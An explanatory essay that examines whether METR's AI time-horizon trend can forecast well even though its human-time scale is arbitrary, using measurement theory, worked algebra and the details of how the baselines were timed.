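# Can a trend forecast well when its scale is arbitrary? Separating predictive validity from measurement validity

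## The trend, its unit and two kinds of validity

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. An AI system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. METR, a non-profit research organisation, introduced the measure in March 2025 with a chart of AI systems released since 2019. The time horizons on that chart double at fairly even intervals.

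People have used the chart for forecasting ever since. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind the chart, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI systems would manage software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts a smaller forecast from January 2026, when the longest horizon on record was about five hours. Doubling a little less than twice a year implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra guessed 24 in case the pace had picked up. By March, that guess already looked too low. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

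The puzzle lies in the unit. An "hour" on the vertical axis is an hour of work by one particular group of people, professionals whom METR paid to do unfamiliar tasks against the clock. A different group would have taken different times, and the horizons would have come out differently. It is also unclear whether the step from one hour to two is as large an advance as the step from eight hours to sixteen. These look like serious defects in a measuring instrument, yet they seem to do the doubling time rather little damage. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the treatment of the human times in several ways, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every one. The horizons were much less steady. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either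 direction. (One bias that the reanalysis could not test, stronger people attempting the harder tasks, might still change the doubling time.)

Anyone using such a trend therefore has to work out which conclusions depend only on the growth rate and which depend on the hours meaning what they appear to mean.

### From tasks to a horizon

METR begins with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks on which it scores AI systems. It has used three versions, TH1, TH1.1 and TH2. The 170 tasks in TH1 come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they vary widely in length. One of the shortest takes three seconds and is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program scores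 every attempt, so the suite includes only work whose outcome a program can check. Each task must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR explains on its web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Each task then needs a human completion time. METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt the task while being timed. It sets aside the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one baseliner succeeds in 40 minutes and another in 90, the geometric mean is the square root of 40 × 90, or 60 minutes. When METR has no usable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate instead, as it does for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

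Next, the AI systems attempt the same tasks. Each works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. An AI system may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times per task. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task produces a graded score, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. The horizon does not depend on how long the AI system itself takes, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can work unattended.

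AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve. Write p for the probability that a given AI system completes a task, and t for the task's human time in minutes. The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when p is 50% and rises with p. On the right, log₂(t) goes up by one each time the human time doubles, so b is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling. For a given b, a larger a means a more capable system. A regression finds the a and b that best fit the system's successes and failures. Setting the left side to zero gives log₂(t) = a/b, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

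Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI system makes eight attempts at each of five tasks.

| Human time of the task | Successes in 8 runs | Observed success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 75% | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 1 | 13% | 12% |

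The best fit has a close to 3 and b close to 0.5, so a/b is about 6 and the horizon is about 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The same curve gives horizons for stricter standards. At p = 80%, the log-odds are about 1.39, which the curve reaches at a little over nine minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar drop in real AI systems, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones and almost the same doubling time.

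A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model can still be consistent on individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

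The trend comes from a second, simpler regression, in which Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each horizon against the date the developer announced the AI system. Adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the quantity itself by a constant, so a straight line here means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Suppose the invented system with the 64-minute horizon had two predecessors, one from 14 months earlier with a horizon of 16 minutes and one from 28 months earlier with a horizon of 4 minutes. The horizon doubled four times in 28 months, or once every seven months, so the forecast for 14 months later is 256 minutes. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, no step in estimating the horizons uses release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

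### From seven months to 3.6

The trend line in the 2025 paper runs from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The doubling time over the whole period was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this slope than in the horizon of any particular system. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy or hard for AI systems, all the horizons shift up or down together and the slope changes little.

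AI systems soon began to outgrow the tasks behind the original estimates, most of which had taken contractors eight hours or less, as METR (2026) explained in its February progress report. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger suite in January 2026, with 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. The new suite gave a long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old suite gave by then, although METR kept its earlier estimates for the oldest AI systems. But the doubling time depended heavily on the trend line's start year, falling to 131 days for a line starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024.

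The second suite also proved too limited for the longest horizons. From May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In a research note that March, METR (2026) had already reported that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in how the curve-fitting penalised extreme values had lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, and those of earlier systems by less.

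METR last updated the trend on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Publicly available models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best model reached about an hour.

The change of pace greatly affects forecasts. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows slightly more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at the new pace and eighteen at the old one. But some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tasks. When the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with the move from TH1 to TH1.1, METR thought it likely that the new tasks had a slightly different spread of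 difficulty and so produced a slightly different trend.

### Two kinds of validity

Predictive validity is how well a number or trend forecasts results that nobody used to build it. A credit score, for example, combines a person's payment record, debts and other information according to a formula. A lender cares whether people with higher scores repay more often, and can find out by waiting. The score could forecast defaults well even if it didn't measure a quantity called creditworthiness, and even if 50 points near the bottom of the range weren't equivalent to 50 points near the top.

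A number has measurement validity if it varies with the attribute it is named after, and does so in equal steps where its users claim equal steps. A ruler has measurement validity for length because its reading goes up when an object is longer but not when it is only heavier, and the centimetre between 3 and 4 is as long as the one between 20 and 21. Psychologists call this construct validity because the attributes they study, such as anxiety or reading ability, are constructs that nobody can measure directly. Nguyen and Fithian apply the term to AI. A reader of METR's chart may assume that the 50% horizon on METR's tasks captures how capable AI systems are at software development, and whether it does is a question of construct validity.

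A number can have predictive validity without measurement validity, or the reverse. A ruler measures a child's height accurately, but that height would be a poor predictor of the child's exam results. The two kinds of validity also require different evidence. Waiting to see what happens settles whether a trend forecasts well, at least for the period observed. It provides much weaker evidence that the scale measures what it is meant to, because a line can forecast the next point on a chart whatever the chart's values represent.

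Predictive validity and measurement validity are easy to confuse. Coast FM, a British radio station, reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the time humans take to do the tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. Calling a system "twice as good" requires a scale of goodness on which "twice" means something, and an accurate forecast of time horizons does not provide one.

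### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls the time-horizon scale arbitrary may be complaining about its unit, its reference population or the spacing of its steps.

The unit is arbitrary, as a metre is. METR could report the same horizons in seconds or working weeks, and only the numbers on the chart would change. The choice of unit is harmless as long as everyone knows the conversion.

A reference population is the group of people whose performance fixes the unit or zero point of a scale. An IQ of 100 is the average score of the people on whom the publisher standardised the test, so the same answers could give a different IQ if the test were standardised on a different sample. The reference population for the time horizon is METR's baseliners. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor with little or no knowledge of the project, and expects its human times to be longer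 than an expert would need. Replacing one group with another is a bigger change than replacing minutes with seconds, because there may be no single conversion factor. Someone who knows the project could be ten times faster than a newcomer on one task and barely faster on another.

Spacing is about whether equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of the attribute. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10 and reliably shows which will scratch which. But the gap in hardness between diamond (10) and corundum (9) is far larger than the gap between corundum and topaz (8). Replacing the ten numbers with any other rising series, which is called rescaling, would preserve the ranking. A scale with even steps is an interval scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, and argues that no measure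 of AI capability is like that. On METR's chart, equal steps upwards are equal ratios of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The three complaints are fairly independent. For example, a ruler marked in widths of one king's thumb has an arbitrary unit and a reference population of one man, but its steps are even.

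### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR took its curve from item response theory, a family of statistical models used in testing people. These models estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together from a table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. A person of ability 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1, and a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 2. Ability is called latent because nobody observes it directly. The answers don't fix the position of the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances the same. In versions that multiply the difference by a slope, the answers don't fix the size of a unit either, because one can stretch the scale and shrink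 the slope to match. Kwa and colleagues depart from the usual procedure by taking the difficulty of a task from the baseliners' times instead of estimating it from the AI systems' successes and failures. The result is therefore in hours, and it depends on the reference population.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single score for each system. It also uses item response theory, but it does not tie the score to human time or any other outside quantity. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off in which Epoch can pool many benchmarks but gets an index that is harder to interpret. The ECI needs no baseliners to set its unit, but its zero point and step size are conventions, and a score comes without a description of the work that a system at that level can do.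 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI systems, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

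## Working out which changes of unit would change the forecast

METR's chart would show different numbers if METR had timed different people, and Epoch AI's would if it had chosen another zero point and step size for the ECI. Some forecasts based on these charts would also change, but others would not. Algebra is enough to work out which ones would change, so forecasters can check this before collecting new evidence.

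### Scale types and permitted rescalings

The vocabulary comes from a dispute in psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. The committee used a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist Stevens as its test case. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. To resolve the disagreement, Stevens (1946) proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* to count any rule for assigning numbers to things as measurement, and then to ask which changes to the numbers would leave the scale fit for its purpose. These changes are the permitted rescalings, and they define the type of scale.

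| Scale type | Permitted rescalings of a value x | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different labels different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function of x | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a positive | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Log-interval | a·x^b, with a and b positive | None in use in 1958 |
| Ratio | ax, with a positive | Length, weight, periods of time |

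The log-interval scale was a later addition. Stevens (1958) described it in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* but knew of no one who had used one. Equal ratios on this scale have equal meaning, but the size of the ratio is a convention. If 2, 4 and 8 are acceptable values for three things, so are their squares, 4, 16 and 64. The logarithms of the values form an interval scale, hence the name.

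Ignoring the scale type can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two pupils in one class score 1 and 9 on a test, and two pupils in another class both score 6. The second class has the higher average, 6 against 5. If the test only ranks pupils, squaring every score is a permitted rescaling because it keeps the pupils in the same order. The first class then has the higher average, 41 against 36.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a numerical statement as meaningful if every permitted rescaling leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. One of their examples is the claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's. The claim is true if the thermometer showed 100°F and then 110°F, but in Celsius those readings are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. Ratios of differences are the same in both scales. If the maximum goes from 60°F to 79°F to 99°F over three days,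 the first rise is 0.95 times the second in either Fahrenheit or Celsius.

The definition applies to whole claims and doesn't ban any operation. Comparing the average temperatures of January and February requires adding temperatures, and the comparison still holds on every temperature scale. "Meaningless" is also milder here than it sounds. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) describe meaningless relationships as those that depend on particular conventions of measurement. The claim about 1.10 becomes clear once someone adds "in Fahrenheit", but it partly reflects the choice of that scale.

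The time horizon is a ratio scale when it measures an amount of working time, since two hours is twice one hour, but the same numbers may be only ordinal as a measure of AI ability.

### Football numbers

The most famous objection to the idea that scale types should limit what people do with numbers is a two-page parable, Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. In it, Professor X teaches his students that they may not average test scores because the scores are only ordinal, but he averages them himself behind a locked door. Guilt drives him into retirement, and the university gives him the right to sell shirt numbers to its football teams. He loads a vending machine with 100 quadrillion shuffled two-digit numbers. The freshman team buys 1,600 of them, then complains that they are too low.

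The professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician averages the numbers, though the professor protests that they are only labels. The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The mean of a random sample of 1,600 typically differs from the true mean by about 16.0/√1600, or 0.4, so a shortfall of 4 is ten times the typical amount. A gap that size has a probability below 1 in 100 whatever the distribution, and the statistician concludes that the freshmen's numbers were hardly a random draw. When the professor objects again, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor goes home and draws a billion more samples from the reshuffled machine, and only two have means as far out as the freshmen's.

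Averaging mere labels seems to have produced a sound conclusion, which Stevens's account says it shouldn't. In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) reply that the conclusion is about the machine. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, and the statistician learned nothing about any player. But a machine can be more or less biased towards low numbers, and that bias has equal steps. If equal numbers of draws from two machines are pooled, the mean is halfway between the two machines' means. The bias is therefore on an interval scale, where averages are fine. Adding 10 to every number, or doubling every number, still leaves the freshmen's mean ten standard errors too low. If the labels were swapped at random, the complaint that the freshmen's numbers are "low" would no longer hold.

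That seems right to me as a matter of logic, and Lord came close to agreeing.

In a follow-up the next year, he advised anyone drawing conclusions about an ordinal property to use methods that rely only on order, whatever the scale. Critics of Stevens kept citing the parable, but Zand Scholten and Borsboom counted only three citations of the follow-up in 55 years.

Many statisticians still think the types do more harm than good. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) point out that percentages, the form most AI benchmark scores take, fit none of the types, because percentages have a floor and a ceiling and can't be shifted even by a constant. Velleman and Wilkinson also argue that, in practice, statistics Stevens's rules forbid have often led to useful decisions. Stevens had conceded as much in 1946, when he allowed averages of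 ordinal scores "a kind of pragmatic sanction", though he added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the disagreement to whether people want numbers to represent how things in the world relate to each other or to predict. Prediction can succeed without any understanding of the mechanism, just as someone can drive well without knowing how a car works.

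A forecast of METR's next time horizon is as legitimate as the statistician's verdict on the machine in Lord's parable, because both are about the numbers a fixed procedure produces. The parable doesn't support a forecast about ability itself, such as that AI systems will be "twice as able" by spring.

### Three kinds of change to the human times

Write the trend as

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the horizon now, t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time. The November figures from Kinniment and colleagues give h₀ = 27 hours and d = 3.6 months. The horizon reaches H hours after d · log₂(H/h₀) months. For a working month of 167 hours this gives the 9.5 months worked out earlier, which means September 2027.

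If METR's baseliners were replaced with people who take c times as long over every task, every horizon would become c times as large. The doubling time would stay at d, because the constant cancels out of the ratio between any two horizons. Only the date of reaching a fixed number of hours would change. It would come d · log₂(c) months sooner, or later if c is below one. With people five times faster, c is 1/5 and the date comes 3.6 × 2.32, or 8.4, months later. The horizon today would be 5.4 of their hours, and it would reach 167 of their hours in 17.8 months, in May 2028.

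Smaller choices also shift the forecast date. According to a METR note on the method's limits, an ordinary average of the baseliners' times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean. If that applied to every task, the one-month date would be about five weeks earlier. A consistent error in the human times of the size ErnestScribbler found, a factor of 2.3, would move the date 4.3 months earlier or later.

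When METR published the chart in March 2025, it remarked that even a tenfold error in the horizons would move its forecast dates by only about two years. With horizons doubling every 7 months, the shift is 7 × log₂(10), or 23 months. At the current pace the same error would move the dates by just 12 months, but the number of doublings left before the one-month mark has fallen faster. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, which left 7.4 doublings, and a tenfold error amounts to 3.3. From 27 hours only 2.6 remain, so if METR's horizons were ten times too low, AI systems would already have passed the mark.

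The gap between two groups of people could also widen as tasks get longer. Suppose a human time of T becomes c·T^g. With g = 1.2, and c set so that one-hour tasks still take an hour, a 16-hour task becomes a 28-hour task and a 167-hour task becomes a 465-hour one. The horizon is now

c · h₀^g · 2^(gt/d)

which is still exponential, but with a doubling time of d/g. For g = 1.2 that is 3.0 months instead of 3.6. On a chart with a logarithmic axis the line stays straight and gets steeper.

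These changes, c·T^g with c and g positive, are exactly the permitted rescalings of Stevens's log-interval scale. METR's success curve survives them too. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, and log₂(c·T^g) is log₂(c) + g·log₂(T), so new values of a and b give every task the same predicted success rate as before. (This ignores the small penalty that METR's fitting puts on extreme values.)

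How large might g be? METR's note argues that errors which grow with task length can't change the doubling time much, because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length. This argument holds up well for the long-run trend, since a factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the human times for the longest tasks are twice too long relative to those for the shortest, one of those doublings is spurious, and the true doubling time is 8% longer than the measured one. The recent trend, from one hour to 27, covers fewer than five doublings. If the same twofold error built up over that range, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.6 months.

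Over the range that the trend covers, the only increasing changes of unit that keep it exponential are multiplying by a constant, raising to a power, or doing both. To see why, suppose that some rescaling f turns the trend into another exponential, k · 2^(t/e). The old horizon reaches h at t = d · log₂(h/h₀). Substituting that date into the new exponential gives f(h) = k · (h/h₀)^(d/e), which is a constant times a power of h.

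A bend in the scale can look just like a change in AI progress. Suppose tasks of up to an hour keep their lengths and longer ones are stretched with g = 1.5, so that four hours becomes eight, 16 becomes 64 and 27 becomes 140. The doubling time is then 3.6 months until the horizon reaches one hour and 2.4 months afterward. The chart would show progress speeding up by half, even though no AI system had changed.

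Most of the longer tasks in METR's earlier suite had estimated times instead of measured ones. The note credits Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, with observing that a systematic error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian give a real example of an uneven rescaling. They used 228 tasks and 26 systems to fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A trend that is perfectly straight in the logarithm of human time would therefore plateau on their scale between 2 and 30 minutes and be roughly straight on either side.

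The analysis above treats the new human time as a function of the old one. Real groups of people would also differ randomly from task to task, so no formula would convert one group's times into the other's. These random differences are less of a threat to the trend: when METR added independent random errors to its human times, the results barely changed.

### Forecasting a particular task

Many people who use the trend care about a particular task rather than a number of hours. Suppose a company wants to know when AI systems will have a 50% chance of successfully translating a particular program into another programming language, a job that would take METR's baseliners 167 hours. The trend suggests that this is about 9.5 months away, at least for a typical job of that length.

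If we re-time every task with the people who are five times faster, the job takes 33.4 hours and today's horizon is 5.4 hours. The ratio between them is still 6.2 and the doubling time hasn't changed, so the forecast is still 9.5 months. The earlier figure of 17.8 months was for a bigger job, which would take the fast group a month and METR's baseliners 835 hours.

Applying any increasing function f to both the horizon h(t) and the task length T leaves the forecast date unchanged, because f(h(t)) equals f(T) exactly when h(t) equals T. With g = 1.2, for instance, the horizon today is 52 hours and the job is 465 hours. That is 3.15 doublings at 3.0 months each, which again gives 9.5 months.

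But the same people have to time both the job and METR's tasks. If the company takes the job's length from its own engineers' records and compares it with METR's horizons, it mixes two reference populations, and the date is off by d · log₂(c).

The proof converts the old trend to the new scale, including any bend that uneven rescaling creates. A forecaster who had only seen the new scale wouldn't know about the bend and would probably fit a straight line. Here are five invented AI systems whose horizons double every 3.6 months, before and after the scale is stretched for tasks longer than an hour.

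| Month of release | Horizon, original scale | Horizon, stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| 7.2 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 21.6 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 28.8 | 16 hours | 64 hours |

The original line reaches a task of 256 hours in month 43.2. On the stretched scale the same task takes 4,096 hours. The best straight line through the logarithms of the five horizons then has a doubling time of 2.9 months and reaches 4,096 hours in month 47.2. The forecast is four months later for the same task and the same AI systems, even though the doubling time looks shorter. This happens because the early points keep the line low, while the stretch multiplies the task's length by 16.

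Fitting the line only to the last three systems brings the date back to month 43.2, because the stretch is a simple power function from one hour upwards. This suggests checking where a plausible rescaling bends. If it bends well below the horizons in use, a line through recent systems gives nearly the same date for a given task on either scale. If it bends among recent systems, or between them and the task, the date depends on the choice of scale.

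The table below sorts some common claims, assuming in each case that the forecaster fits a new straight line after the change.

| Claim | Times multiplied by c | Times become c·T^g | Uneven stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system has a longer horizon than another | Holds | Holds | Holds, barring near-ties |
| Growth is exponential | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| A given task reaches even odds on a given date | Holds | Holds | Date can move |
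| Progress is twice as fast as it used to be | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| The doubling time is 3.6 months | Holds | Becomes 3.6/g | No single doubling time |
| The horizon reaches 167 hours on a given date | Date moves | Date moves | Date moves |

The claim that progress is twice as fast depends less on the choice of unit than the doubling times do. Raising human times to a power g divides both the old doubling time of seven months and the new one of 3.6 months by g, so their ratio stays at about 1.9. Only a change that stretches some parts of the logarithmic time scale more than others can create or hide an acceleration.

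### Making any rising trend exponential

Anyone free to stretch a scale unevenly in any way they like can turn any series that keeps rising into an exponential one, even if it isn't a straight line to begin with.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% in one year and 60%, 70% and 75% in the next three. Progress is slowing, with gains of 20 points, then 10, then 5. If we relabel the four scores 1, 2, 4 and 8, their order stays the same, but the series now doubles every year. With the labels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, it grows tenfold every year.

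The same method works for any continuous series y(t) that never stops rising. Each value y occurs on exactly one date, u(y), so we can relabel y as 2^(u(y)/d) for any positive d. Larger values occur on later dates and get larger labels, so this is a permitted rescaling of an ordinal scale. On date t the label is 2^(t/d), an exponential with doubling time d.

Conversely, replacing a horizon of h hours with h/(1 + h), which also preserves order, turns METR's exponential into a curve that levels off just below its ceiling of 100%. One hour becomes 50%, 27 hours becomes 96% and 167 hours becomes 99.4%.

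If a scale only ranks AI systems, calling their progress exponential, linear or slowing adds nothing to saying that it is going up. Even with length, we have some choice of scale. As Hand explains, the usual numbers for length add up when we lay rods end to end in a straight line. If we instead joined rods at right angles and measured between their free ends, we could use the squares of the usual numbers, which add up for that operation. We could also give each rod the exponential of its usual length and multiply where we now add. On that scale, a plant that grows by a centimetre a day would be growing exponentially. Saying that the plant grows at a steady rate is informative because people settled on the usual numbers long before anyone measured this plant.

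A time horizon is partly independent in the same way. The human times don't depend on the release dates of AI systems, but the choice of tasks is less independent. METR says it mostly builds tasks that AI systems can't yet do but might manage within a year or two.

The relabelling trick covers only values that the series has already reached. To predict next year's label, someone has to say now which label a score of 80% will get. If they wait for next year's score and then label it 16, the exponential will fit whatever the score is, so it hasn't predicted anything. But human times for METR's longer tasks can be measured before any AI system completes those tasks, so the next horizon could miss the trend line.

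## Tracing the unit to the people who were timed

Human times can be used to test a forecast only if someone has measured them, and METR has measured fewer than its chart suggests. Checking the unit starts with who was timed, what their pay rewarded, which of their attempts counted and how METR turned those attempts into one number per task. The next step is to look at the tasks for which METR had no usable timing.

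### Who the baseliners were

For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

TH1 combines three sets of tasks, and "human time" means something different in each.

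| Set of tasks | Who did them | What the human time is |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA: 66 tasks of up to 30 seconds | METR's own staff | Time to read a question and answer it |
| HCAST: 97 tasks from 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors | Time to finish, including reading the instructions |
| RE-Bench: 7 machine-learning research tasks | Outside contractors | Eight hours, by convention |

METR chose an eight-hour time limit for RE-Bench and told people to get the best score they could within it. It then used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI systems.

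For tasks shorter than about one minute, METR's staff were timed, and the clock started only after they had read the general instructions. For longer tasks, contractors were timed, and the clock ran while they read. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task timed at ten minutes may therefore contain only five minutes of work, while the same overhead makes little difference to a five-hour task.

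In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin collects details of recruitment and pay from METR's HCAST paper. METR found its 140 baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and each attempted about four tasks. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. The bonus for completing a task was half the person's hourly rate times the average time baseliners spent on it, and the fastest person received a further bonus of the full rate times that average. Someone earning $80 an hour would get an extra $120 for completing a task that averaged three hours, and another $240 for being the fastest.

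### From attempts to a human time

Baseliners made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. METR leaves the failures out of its human times, partly because working out how the chance of success rises with time spent would take many more attempts at each task. Kwa and colleagues also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme encouraged some to guess or give up early, because they could expect to earn more on another task.

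Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. If one person finishes in two hours and two others give up after six, the task's human time is recorded as two hours. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded, so Kwa and colleagues expected those human times to be too short.

Kwa and colleagues also applied METR's formula to the baseliners themselves and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this artificially low because so many of the failures came from the incentives.

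A measure that relies on how often the baseliners succeeded can therefore give wild results. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* describes one such measure, based on the task length at which an AI system's success rate meets that of the baseliners. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people had done twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, would be 35.9 minutes by this measure. METR's own measure is steadier because it uses only the times of people who succeeded, not how many did.

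METR combines those times with a geometric mean because they are roughly log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve while the times themselves have a long tail of slow attempts. If three people take 1, 1.5 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.3 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.5 hours, largely because of the slowest person. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts the success of AI systems better. That is a good reason to use it in a forecast, but it doesn't make 2.3 hours the "true" length of the task.

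METR uses expert estimates for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, and these estimates are concentrated among the long tasks. When it introduced TH1.1, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Expert estimates and single timings are both rough. METR estimated in its March 2026 research note that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some estimates are clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

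### Contractors and maintainers on the same work

A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how much the choice of people can matter. They took real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of METR's own code repositories, recorded how long its maintainers took to resolve them, and then gave the same issues to outside baseliners. The maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, on a scale from 0 (needs fundamental rework) to 1 (acceptable as is).

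Only four issues have times from both groups.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Reweight the data in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue, slightly altered for the contractor | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |

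Kwa and colleagues summarise the gap as 5 to 18 times. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12.

Three AI systems from 2024 also attempted the issues. Their results were much worse than the maintainers' times would predict but reasonably consistent with the contractors' times. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, and the AI systems failed to do it properly in about 30 runs. The same task took a contractor an hour and a half, and most AI systems at the time could not complete tasks of that length. The hours on METR's chart are therefore closer to those of a capable person new to the code than to those of its maintainer.

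However, contractors and AI systems struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools or the statistics, while the AI systems knew both but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Their results happened to be similar in 2024 but may not be now.

Suppose a company's records show that a job takes its own engineers 20 hours. If the ratios in the experiment applied, the job would take 100 to 360 hours on METR's scale. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, ignoring this difference would make the forecast 8 to 15 months too early. But the ratios come from jobs that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes. On longer jobs a newcomer has time to learn the code, so the gap may well be smaller. One of the issues took a maintainer nearly four hours and could have helped to test this, but the experiment has no contractor time for it.

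### Witkin's objections to the baselines

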